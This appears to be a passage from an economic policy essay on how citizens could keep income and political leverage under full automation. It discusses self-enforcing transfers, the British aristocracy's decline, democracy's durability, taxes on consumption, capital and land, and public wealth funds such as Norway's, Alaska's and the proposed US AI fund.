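But the owners could sustain other arrangements in the same way. With a δ of 0.95, any payment between 0 and 17 would be self-enforcing. If the owners agreed to keep honouring one another's contracts but pay nothing to anyone else, each would have 100 a year instead of 95, and the people who lost the payments would have no say in the decision.

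Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners happen to cooperate only with owners who make an annual gift to the public. They warn that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end it, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A tax law is harder to change than a custom, but the owners could renegotiate the law too if nobody else had leverage.

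One possible shock is that owners come to need each other less. An owner with his own robot factories and guards might depend on the others for only 5 of his income. If they shut him out, he would then lose no more than the tax costs him, and he would gain 5 in the first year by refusing to pay.

The payments could also stop if owners' expectations of each other changed, even if nobody's wealth did. If only some owners shut out a cheat, he loses only part of the 20. In the example, an owner with a δ of 0.95 helps to enforce the tax only if he expects at least 37% of the others to do so. A war or a disputed election could push expectations below that level.

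Owners might still avoid renegotiating because they fear being expelled next, much as Assadi expects AI systems to hesitate before seizing human property. Ending the transfer gains each owner 5 a year, but an owner whom the others later expelled and dispossessed would lose 95. An owner should therefore oppose ending the transfer if he thinks doing so carries more than a 5% chance that he will lose his property this way. If the transfer were only 1, a chance above 1% would be enough, so small transfers are safer than large ones. But the largest owners have the least reason to fear expulsion and probably the most influence over any new deal.

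### The pensioner comparison

Pensions are the largest transfer rich countries make to people who mostly do not work. Patel estimates that an American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20% of it to old people. Most would not voluntarily give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. Patel suggests that AI systems might support humans in a similar way, but he warns that taxpayers might well leave if the rate were 99%. The same reasoning could apply to human owners of capital.

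Pensioners have other protections, though. Most workers expect to grow old, and a worker who voted to abolish state pensions would keep the fifth of his pay that now funds them but lose his own pension later. Someone who owns robot factories doesn't expect to end up on a basic income. He might worry that his descendants will squander the family fortune, but a trust would protect them more cheaply than funding a basic income for everyone.

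Pensioners can also say they paid into the system. People who had worked before full automation could say the same, but their grandchildren could not. This protection might therefore last about a lifetime, or longer if medicine greatly extended lives.

Many pensioners have working children who would have to support them if the state did not. Those children have leverage even if their parents have none. After full automation, most recipients' relatives would be living on transfers too.

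Finally, pensioners vote, often in greater numbers than the young. Their legal right to vote could survive automation, but that would not prove that transfers would last, because the dispute is about whether powerful people would still obey voters.

People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better comparison, since many of them have never paid in and most taxpayers don't expect to join them. But they have relatives who work, and supporting them takes a small part of national income. These examples show that a minority can do without leverage of its own when most people have some, but they provide much less evidence about a society where most people have none.

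### What happened to the British aristocracy

Patel's critic cited Europe's aristocracy as a group that lost its economic power and then its political power. Britain's aristocrats did lose both, but slowly.

The British aristocracy's wealth, power and status peaked together in 1870, according to *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's book of the same name. Industry had been outgrowing farming for decades by then, but landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, according to a Macmillan history textbook. *Aristocrats at Bay*, a review of Cannadine's book in First Things, reports that fewer than 5,000 men owned 56% of England.

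| Date | What landed families lost |
|---|---|
| 1832 | Many of the small constituencies whose members of Parliament they had effectively chosen |
| 1846 | The tariffs on imported grain that had protected farm prices |
| 1873–96 | Much of their farm income, as cheap American grain arrived |
| 1910–22 | Much of their land, in a wave of sales |
| 1911 | The power of the House of Lords to block taxes and most other laws |
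| 1999 | All but 92 of their hereditary seats in the Lords |
| 2026 | The remaining hereditary seats |

In Cannadine's *Decline and Fall*, the aristocracy's political decline followed from its financial decline. *Babbled of green fields* (Bentley, 1990) summarises the book's starting point as the aristocracy going broke in the last two decades of Queen Victoria's reign. *Decline and Fall* estimates that about a quarter of England's land changed hands between 1912 and 1920.

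The aristocracy kept its veto over laws for almost 40 years after farm incomes began to fall. It lost the veto after the Lords rejected the 1909 budget, which included new taxes on land. The elected government threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote the old ones, and the Lords gave way. Their legal right to block laws had protected the landowners until a group with more leverage removed it.

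Hereditary peers kept some seats in the House of Lords for more than 150 years after the farming depression began. The *House of Lords Act 1999* removed 667 of them. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* received royal assent on 18 March, the New Law Journal reports, and the last 77 left on 29 April.

By then their role had long been limited. The New York Review of Books describes how aristocrats who had lost the power to nominate members of Parliament and appoint magistrates became mayors, university chancellors and chairmen of public bodies. Citizens of an automated country might similarly keep elections as a ceremony, and the real rulers would give up very little by allowing them.

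New wealth has also entered the House of Lords. Macartney (2026), in *From aristocracy to 'assetocracy'*, found that more than 260 peers held several shareholdings worth over £100,000 each, and that 14 were on a list of Britain's richest people.

Future citizens with no capital would be in a weaker position than the aristocrats, many of whom never lost their economic power completely. They also owned land under towns, docks, railways and mines, which Pollard describes as highly profitable. But citizens have more public support for their political power than the peers had, because many people today believe strongly that everyone should have a vote, whereas by 1911 few thought that dukes should be able to overrule an elected government.

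Farmers are a more encouraging example. They produce less than 2% of the European Union's output, yet farm policy receives about a third of the EU budget. But they grow food that people need and can block roads with tractors, so they have plenty of leverage for their numbers.

It is hard to say how long the same process would take under full automation. If political habits fade as generations pass, citizens might keep real power for several decades after losing their economic role. But habits might instead fade as the economy changes. Britain's economy roughly doubled between the start of the farming depression and the loss of the Lords' veto, so if an automated economy doubled every year, citizens might keep real power for about a year.

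### Whether democracy is a fad

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel predicted that democracy would probably decline within the next several centuries. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends have lasted about two centuries and then reversed, including ancient Greek democracy and European witch-hunting, which took off in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

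Garfinkel also gave an economic reason, drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson. Landed elites had a lot to fear from democracy because voters could easily divide up an estate. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from some redistribution, such as schools that trained their workers. So they had less reason than landowners to resist democracy, while crowded cities and mass armies made resisting it more dangerous.

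Automation could reverse both changes. Machines could suppress protests, and strikes would be useless. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because voters would be more motivated to redistribute income that plainly had nothing to do with merit, and they could do so without disrupting production. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation in which democracy happens to flourish.

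He first estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in proper democracies in a thousand years, assuming humans still existed and governed themselves. After reading comments on the essay, he lowered this to 65% and called it "mostly made-up".

Some commenters questioned his use of history. Hunter-gatherer bands may have made decisions collectively for far longer than states have existed, which would make autocracy the exception. Other researchers think many of these bands were more unequal than this suggests. Christianity and Islam show that some social trends last well over a thousand years. Nobody has compiled a proper list of long trends and how they ended, so the historical pattern alone justifies little confidence either way.

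Another reply is that democracy may be hard to remove once established. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) examined evidence from 1920 to 2019 and found that high levels of economic development sustain democracy, and that democracies in decline survived more often than they broke down. The political scientist Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimated an extremely low risk of breakdown in the United States, far lower than in any democracy that has failed.

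A low annual risk is still compatible with Garfinkel's forecast. If a democracy had a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, the chance of at least one breakdown would be about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000 years. These studies are therefore more reassuring about the coming decades than about the coming centuries. They also cover rich countries that needed their workers, and nobody knows whether wealth itself protects democracy or whether the educated, organised workforce that has come with it does.

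Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, tries to separate the reasons democracies arose from the reasons they last. If they last because they perform better than dictatorships, they might survive after their original causes are gone. Von Knebel cites a study in which income per person rose by about 20% after democratisation, and others in which democracies were more likely to win wars and better at solving complex problems.

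Von Knebel expects AI to erode these advantages. It could help dictators gather information that frightened subordinates now hide from them, and an automated economy would gain little from better-educated citizens. Voters' power to remove a leader who makes terrible decisions might remain an advantage, because a dictator can ignore even excellent advice. That would help a democracy compete with other countries, but it wouldn't stop a group inside it from taking over.

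Garfinkel himself mentions two ways automation could help democracy. Machines could count votes and enforce the law in ways that would be very hard for a future government to change, although they could entrench a dictatorship just as well. And if owners became rich enough, giving up half their wealth might matter much less to them than it would now.

### How far a little generosity would go

Under that second possibility, people without leverage might depend on goodwill and still live well. If output were 100 times today's, 1% of it would equal everything produced today. In the United States, sharing that 1% equally would give each person about $90,000 a year, or $360,000 for a family of four. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, along with private charity, might let even the poor "live like kings".

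Worldwide, the same 1% would provide only about $14,000 per person. That would make a huge difference to most people, but giving everyone $90,000 would take more than 6%. American owners might be generous only to other Americans. A payment to every person would also get more expensive as the population grew, and Astral Codex Ten points out that someone would have to limit how many children people could have. Whoever funded the payments could then influence that limit.

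Foreign aid is a useful guide to how much governments give to people who have no leverage over them, because recipients cannot vote in the donor country and have usually never paid taxes there. Rich countries' governments give about 0.3% of national income. If their output grew to 100 times today's level, the same share would be worth 30% of what they produce now. But such income can be insecure. When the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, the people abroad who relied on it could do nothing to stop it.

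The money would also buy less of anything that machines cannot make more of. If owners of capital wanted the same land as everyone else, people who received 1% of all income could afford only about 1% of that land, however cheap food and medicine became.

Generosity is much less likely to give people control than to make them rich. An owner who gives away 1% of his capital keeps the other 99%. If he gave the recipients a binding vote over his capital, they could vote to take more, so he would risk losing all of it. An owner willing to make everyone rich might still refuse to let them decide anything. If he later halved the payments, they could not strike, and they could take him to court only if the courts were independent of the owners. This is the commitment problem again, except that nobody pressured the owner into making the promise.

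Competition among owners could gradually reduce generosity too. Trammell and Patel argue that the people who save most eventually own almost everything, and money given away is not saved. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and each earns 30% a year, but one reinvests everything while the other gives some income away. After a century, the donor will have 79% as much as his rival if he gives away 1% of his income each year, and about a tenth as much if he gives away 10%.

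Slight generosity could therefore survive for a long time, unless owners were close to fighting and a small advantage might decide who won. A tax on every owner would remove the penalty for generosity, though countries that taxed their owners could still fall behind those that did not.

Competition between rulers might sometimes help ordinary people. Astral Codex Ten imagines very rich rulers of different planets trying to attract subjects by offering better living conditions. This would work only if rulers wanted human subjects, perhaps for company or prestige, and let them leave.

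### Whether inequality matters if everyone is rich

Mowshowitz sees nothing wrong with one person owning a nice apartment while another owns a galaxy. He would happily accept a thousand times what he has now and an end to ageing, even if others owned vastly more. He cites a large review of earlier studies, published in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. He also sees no reason why human minds should be entitled to roughly equal wealth if more capable AI minds are not.

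Patel disagrees. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies, even if everyone else had a real income of $10 million a year. Early investment choices would have fixed each family's position, and such differences would be hard to justify. Astral Codex Ten describes a related worry about status rather than purchasing power, that children would live in their parents' shadow because nothing they did could change their place in society.

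Neither money nor evidence about well-being can settle this part of the disagreement, because someone can be very comfortable and still think the distribution is unjust. Studies of today's societies also provide little evidence about one in which a few families own galaxies.

Mowshowitz does accept the danger that wealth turns into power, and quotes the investor Paul Graham, who fears that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons and buy up the news media. Graham used to tell people that technology billionaires did not do these things, but says he no longer can. A reader of Mowshowitz's post added that studies of individual happiness measure the wrong outcome, because the danger is that an unequal society becomes too unstable to protect democracy or property.

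Mowshowitz is content with inequality only if the political system is stable enough for everyone to enjoy their wealth in peace. Someone who receives $10 million a year from owners who could stop paying has a reason to care how powerful those owners are, even if he doesn't envy them.

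## Ways to tax capital and spread control of it

A government that still answered to its citizens could tax the owners of capital or give some of the capital to citizens. Taxes are more familiar, but most of today's taxes would raise little revenue in an automated economy.

### What to tax when few people work

As capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most a government can raise by taxing wages falls towards zero. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what could replace those taxes at two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so a government can tax their spending. In the second, AI systems use more and more of the output for their own purposes, and the government has to tax the capital itself.

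A constant consumption tax has an advantage over a tax on capital income. People pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or in 30 years, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. In an economy without wages, it is equivalent to a one-time levy on the wealth people already hold:

equivalent levy = τ / (1 + τ)

Here τ is the tax as a fraction of the pre-tax price. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%, which corresponds to a levy of 27%. A rate of 100% corresponds to a levy of 50%. A government could in theory keep raising the rate and sharing out the revenue until everyone consumed nearly the same amount, but people would evade a very high rate or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see a supporting role for taxes on the return to capital.

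Their reasoning also applies to taxes aimed at AI. A tax on the AI services that consumers buy is a consumption tax and does little harm to investment. A tax on the computers or robots that businesses use makes investment more expensive, so on this reasoning it should mostly wait until the later stage.

For that stage they model a single AI entity that owns all the capital, while people live on what the government takes from it. Taking more now leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on next year's well-being relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%.

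The government applies that rate to the capital as well as to the year's new output, so the tax is more like a wealth tax than an income tax. Suppose the entity starts the year with 100 units of capital and ends it with 120 after its own spending. A 4% tax takes 4.8 units, nearly a quarter of the growth. If people are less willing to wait for a richer future, the best rate in this example rises to about 11%.

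The model is useful for choosing a tax rate but does not address how to keep the power to impose one, because it assumes that people still control a government that can collect taxes from an entity that owns everything.

### Why a flat consumption tax lets ownership concentrate

A consumption tax could make everybody comfortable without spreading ownership. Suppose the rate is 100%, so half of what people pay in shops goes to the government. An owner with $1 billion who spends $1 million a year pays $500,000 in tax, or 0.05% of his fortune. He still controls the rest and can reinvest it. Another billionaire who spends $50 million pays $25 million, the same fraction of her spending. Her fortune grows more slowly than his, as it did before the tax.

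Sharing the revenue equally slows the concentration of capital, because some people will save part of what they receive. But Trammell and Patel argue that if large investors earn higher returns, they will still end up with practically all the capital. To prevent this, a government has to take a larger fraction of large fortunes than of small ones over time. A progressive consumption tax could do that in theory, but the rich could postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate, and they would control the capital in the meantime.

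Trammell and Patel therefore prefer a progressive tax on capital itself, although they expect it to do more economic damage than it would today. When machines build more machines, lower saving permanently reduces the growth rate. If a tax cut growth from 10% to 8% a year, the economy after 50 years would be 40% of the size it would have been without the tax. It would still be 47 times its original size, so people who owned nothing would probably welcome the tax, but a government worried about a faster-growing rival might not.

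Inheritance taxes should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Roughly half of the money people leave behind is money they kept in case they lived longer, so they would have saved most of it even with the tax. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. This would achieve little if medicine kept owners alive for centuries, so in that case Trammell and Patel suggest requiring owners to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. This would prevent owners from outgrowing everyone else by saving nearly all their wealth.

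### How quickly capital can leave

Governments tax capital income more lightly than pay, probably mainly because people care much more about where they live than where their machines are. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with the same amount of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so he makes all new investments in the other. They estimate that the low-tax country will have twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and by the end of the first year if it earns 100%.

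Their example assumes that equipment in the high-tax country hardly depreciates. An investor can also move capital by declining to replace whatever wears out. If *r* is the annual return after depreciation and *d* is the fraction of its value that equipment loses each year, then:

years until twice as much is abroad = ln(1.5) / ln[(1 + r)/(1 − d)]

| Annual return | No depreciation | 10% depreciation | 30% depreciation |
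|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |
| 30% | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

With chips that lose 30% of their value annually, an investor could do this within a year even at today's returns. Other things hold capital in place for now, including skilled workers, power lines and buildings that last for decades. Full automation would remove the need for local workers. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories might eventually operate in international waters or in space, where no government can tax them.

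A government can also tax people on capital they hold abroad, as the United States does with its citizens. This tax is harder to escape because the owner has to move or give up citizenship. But a few hundred owners can emigrate more easily than a few million, and other countries would probably welcome someone who owned most of a country's capital.

### Tax havens and the global minimum tax

Tax havens now rely on larger countries for most of what they consume, so those countries could punish them without much harm to themselves. A haven's small workforce limits how much it can produce, but full automation would remove that limit. Suppose a haven has 1% of the world's capital and attracts all new investment. It would have more than half after 14 years if the world's capital grew by 5% a year, and after only one year if it doubled annually. Trammell and Patel warn that the haven might then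 be strong enough to threaten any country that tried to impose sanctions.

Nobody expects every investor to move at once, and countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to a haven. But they would have to refuse early, before the haven could make its own chips. Trammell and Patel have a "tenuous hope" that AI might help governments detect cheating and commit themselves to punishing it.

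The global minimum corporate tax is the closest thing to a worldwide tax on capital. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a tax haven charges only 5%, the government of the parent company's home country can collect the other 10%. If that government doesn't, other countries where the company does business can, so a haven can't protect companies simply by refusing to join.

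The European Union, Britain and Japan began to apply the rules in 2024, but the United States never adopted them. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from both kinds of top-up tax, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. These companies must still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. Governments can therefore design a tax that havens cannot easily undercut, but a powerful country can still obtain an exemption for its companies, and most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States.

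The rules also exempt part of the return on physical assets. The exempt amount will eventually equal 5% of the assets' value. A $1 billion robot factory in a country with no corporate tax would then owe 15% on only half of a $100 million profit. If it earned $1 billion, it would owe 15% on all but $50 million, so the exemption would hardly matter in a very fast-growing economy. A flat 15% rate would raise revenue but do nothing to stop the largest owners from pulling ahead.

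### Land, natural resources and monopoly profits

Landowners cannot move their land abroad, and taxing land does not reduce how much of it exists. Korinek and Lockwood extend this argument to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare mineral deposits and data that nobody can reproduce. It also applies to monopoly profits beyond what a company needed to justify investing. In principle, a government could take nearly all of these "rents" without discouraging anything useful, but it would have difficulty telling monopoly profits from the rewards of risky investments that happened to succeed.

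Natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, and a government that tried to collect more would leave owners with land nobody wanted. But if American output grew a hundredfold and resources kept the same share, taxing away all resource income would raise about $450,000 per person each year, enough to support people very well. The owners of everything else would keep 95% of income and continue to accumulate wealth.

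That could change in the long run. Once solar panels and factories covered most of the available land, land would become the scarce input, and Trammell and Patel expect its share of income to approach 100%. A country that established a strong land tax early would then have a claim on most of the economy's income without taxing machines.

### The California billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Its sponsor, a healthcare workers' union, said the tax would raise $100 billion, mostly to replace cuts in federal healthcare funding. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, and its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.

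The $378 million was less than 0.4% of the revenue at stake. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, so spending $100 million against the tax would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the tax passing by more than two percentage points. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million to a committee opposing the tax.

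Money was only one reason it failed. Governor Gavin Newsom and several groups that usually side with Democrats also campaigned against the tax, partly because California already depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Brin and Larry Page had begun to cut their ties with the state before the vote. About half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, although none of them would have had to pay it. The simple theory that people vote for taxes that benefit them predicts much more support.

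LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that voters did approve a different tax on high incomes. They may trust a tax on income more than a tax on assets that owners haven't sold. But an income tax leaves most of the growth of a fortune untaxed while it stays invested, and most wealth would accumulate through such growth under full automation.

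The attempt also left large fortunes better protected than before. Billionaires had put a rival measure on the ballot, Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, call it a new obstacle to future wealth taxes. The measure led by 2.6 percentage points with an estimated 96% of votes counted, according to an Associated Press count cited in Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund healthcare.

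### Giving citizens the capital itself

The idea of spreading ownership in response to automation is more than 60 years old. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked how people would live if machines produced abundant goods but almost all the income went to a few owners. He wanted private capital to be widely held, which he called a "property-owning democracy", and the state to own some capital and share the returns.

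The philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's phrase. He objected that an ordinary welfare state lets a small group own most of the economy and only then redistributes income. Spreading capital beforehand would make it harder for that group to control the economy and, through it, politics.

Piketty proposed a version in *Capital and Ideology* (2019). At age 25, each citizen would receive a sum equal to about 60% of average wealth, paid for by progressive taxes on wealth and inheritance. Because the taxes continue, they would redistribute capital in every generation. He would also give employees half the votes on company boards. A fully automated company has no employees to cast those votes, but his proposal to limit the votes of the largest shareholders could still work.

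Trammell and Ho rank the schemes by how much control each gives citizens, but the schemes also differ in who could end them and what would happen if a company moved abroad.

| Scheme | Who can end it | Who votes the shares | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | The donors | Donors may continue or stop |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | The government | Private owners | The state may lose the tax revenue that funds payments |
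| Sovereign wealth fund (SWF) | The government | The fund's managers or officials | The fund keeps its votes and dividends |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | A government willing to take private property | Citizens, or managers they appoint | Citizens keep their votes and dividends |
| UBC with kill switches | Anyone who can seize or disable the switches | Citizens | Citizens can stop equipment before it leaves, or afterwards if the switches still work |

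The entries on moving abroad assume that the new host country respects the rights of foreign shareholders, such as a pension fund in Ohio. A host country powerful enough to ignore sanctions might also be able to ignore those rights.

People could buy shares with a basic income, so the state needs a reason to give them capital instead of cash. Trammell and Ho suggest that many people would save too little because they grew up in a world where they could always earn a living. Widely held capital might also protect people who own none, just as America's founders thought widespread gun ownership protected everyone from an oppressive government. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that small savers cannot invest in.

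Citizens can lose universal basic capital even if no one confiscates it. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or entrusted them to funds that collapsed, and later deals gave a few men control of many of the most valuable companies. A government could ban citizens from selling their shares, or limit how much they could sell each year. A ban would protect citizens' ownership but also give the state a continuing role in managing it.

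Suppose citizens directly owned 40% of an automated country's machines, each with a kill switch, and half of them switched theirs off. Output would fall by about 20%. If the remaining capital doubled every year, the other owners could replace the lost output in just under four months. That might be long enough to force a negotiation. But anyone who hacked the switches could shut down much of the economy at once, and a government expecting a shutdown could disable them in advance. The disruption would also depend on which machines citizens owned, since switching off a delivery robot is much less disruptive than switching off a power station.

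### Funds in Norway, Alaska and Sweden

Norway's oil fund, now worth roughly $2 trillion, shows that a public owner can become very large without taking over companies. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, invests only outside Norway, and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any company. Part of the central bank manages it and votes the shares. Governments aim to spend no more than about 3% of its value each year, and the money pays for public services. That limit is a political guideline and depends on politicians continuing to accept it.

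The fund also shows how an owner can come to depend on what it owns. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules for excluding companies on ethical grounds, pending a review. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. A state with a large stake in AI companies would face the same conflict whenever a safety rule threatened their profits.

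Alaska's fund pays residents directly. Voters created it in 1976 by amending the state constitution to require that at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties go into the fund. The state cannot spend the principal without another amendment, but the legislature can spend the earnings. In 1999 more than four in five voters rejected a plan to use part of the earnings for government services.

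Alaska's governor cut the dividend from the state's fund in 2016, and the state's supreme court then ruled that the legislature has to approve the payment each year and that the governor can veto it. In 2025 residents received $1,000 each from a fund that held more than $100,000 per resident. Alaskans have kept the capital, which the state constitution protects, but have lost control over much of its income because the constitution doesn't guarantee the annual dividend.

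Sweden came closest to transferring control of its large companies. In 1976 the country's main trade union confederation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner, under which larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to funds run by the unions. The funds would have gained majority control of a company with a 10% rate of profit after about 35 years. At the returns some people expect from full automation, they would have gained it in less than a decade.

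Business owners fought the plan, and some 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that year. Five regional funds received money from a tax on profits and a small payroll charge, and none could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. The funds owned only a few per cent of Swedish shares when a centre-right government dissolved them in 1992. Much of their money went to scientific research.

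Swedish workers had one of the world's strongest labour movements and a sympathetic government, but that leverage alone was not enough to make Meidner's plan succeed. The plan would have taken control from existing owners, whereas Norway and Alaska put new oil income into their funds. This contrast suggests that citizens can acquire capital most easily before anyone else has a settled claim to it.

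### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

The largest current proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would take stock from existing owners. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his Senate office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million.

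Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits and pay no dividends. If the companies in the fund did the same, the fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares each year to make the payments. Its stake, and with it the public's share of the votes, would fall from 50% to 25% in less than 14 years.

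A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes this influence as sweeping. The concern is reasonable, because an aspiring autocrat would have to win over only four members to direct the public's share of the AI industry. Letting citizens instruct the fund how to vote would make it harder to capture, though few citizens would have time to study each question.

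AI companies have offered much smaller stakes. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay returns directly to citizens. The Decoder notes that the proposal does not say who would finance the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American public fund. If the gift covered the same companies as Sanders's bill and the fund paid out 5% of its value annually, each American would receive about $100 a year.

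President Donald Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes Anthropic as "sitting it out". The government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. A stake on those terms gives the public a share of the profits but very little control.

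Companies may themselves want the state as a shareholder. Ethan Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of a company would lose 50 cents for every dollar of profit the company lost to a new safety rule, and would have a reason to rescue the company if it failed.

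How well a fund protects citizens also depends on which assets it owns. The model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that hardware will eventually receive nearly all income. If so, shares in software developers would protect citizens less than shares in the companies that own data centres, robots and chip factories. The broader portfolio that OpenAI proposes would be better in this respect, although its proposal does not specify a sum.

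The United States has also begun a tiny version of universal basic capital. Under a 2025 law, each American child born from 2025 through 2028 can receive $1,000 in an account that invests in American shares. Average American wealth is roughly $500,000 per person, so the grant is about 0.2% of the average, compared with the 60% that Piketty proposed. But a future government could add money to these accounts.

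### When to act

Citizens have the most bargaining power while companies still need workers and politicians still need votes, which favours acquiring capital early. Korinek and Lockwood also recommend preparing with public funds and universal basic capital, because both work as insurance. Shares acquired this way earn a modest return if AI disappoints, but if it replaces most workers, they become much more valuable at the same time as revenue from taxes on pay collapses.

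Buying enough shares would be slow. American companies' shares are worth roughly twice the country's annual output, so a fund that spent 1% of output on them each year would acquire about 0.5% of them annually and take ten years to own 5%. Buying would take longer if the fund started after prices had risen, unless the state used taxes or took shares without paying.

Albrecht's objection that taxing capital lowers wages is strongest against early wealth taxes, because most people still live on their wages and full automation may be decades away. A country that introduced such a tax alone would also lose investment to other countries, and might have less capital left to share when automation arrived.

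Promising to tax wealth only once might reduce the damage, since people cannot undo savings they have already made. But investors would have good reason to doubt the promise, because a government that had raised a great deal of money without immediate harm would be tempted to do it again. A 5% wealth tax repeated every year would take the entire return from someone earning 5%. Korinek and Lockwood consider this a serious objection to one-time levies on capital.

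Campaigning too early also has political risks, and polls are a poor guide to which proposals can win against organised opposition. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). Five months later, a much smaller tax lost in California after an expensive campaign, and the same election produced a ban on wealth taxes.

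These objections are weaker against other early measures. A land tax cannot drive land abroad, and a fund that buys shares at market prices does not make investors fear confiscation. Before they need the money, governments could also improve their consumption taxes and learn to measure monopoly profits. Korinek and Lockwood advise doing both.

A legislature could also pass a capital tax now that would begin only if labour's share of income fell below, say, 40%. Investors would face no extra tax while most people still lived on their wages. But a later legislature could repeal the law before it took effect, when workers had lost much of their leverage and owners had the most to gain from repeal. Shares that citizens already held would be somewhat harder to take back, because the government would have to take property from millions of people used to the income from it.
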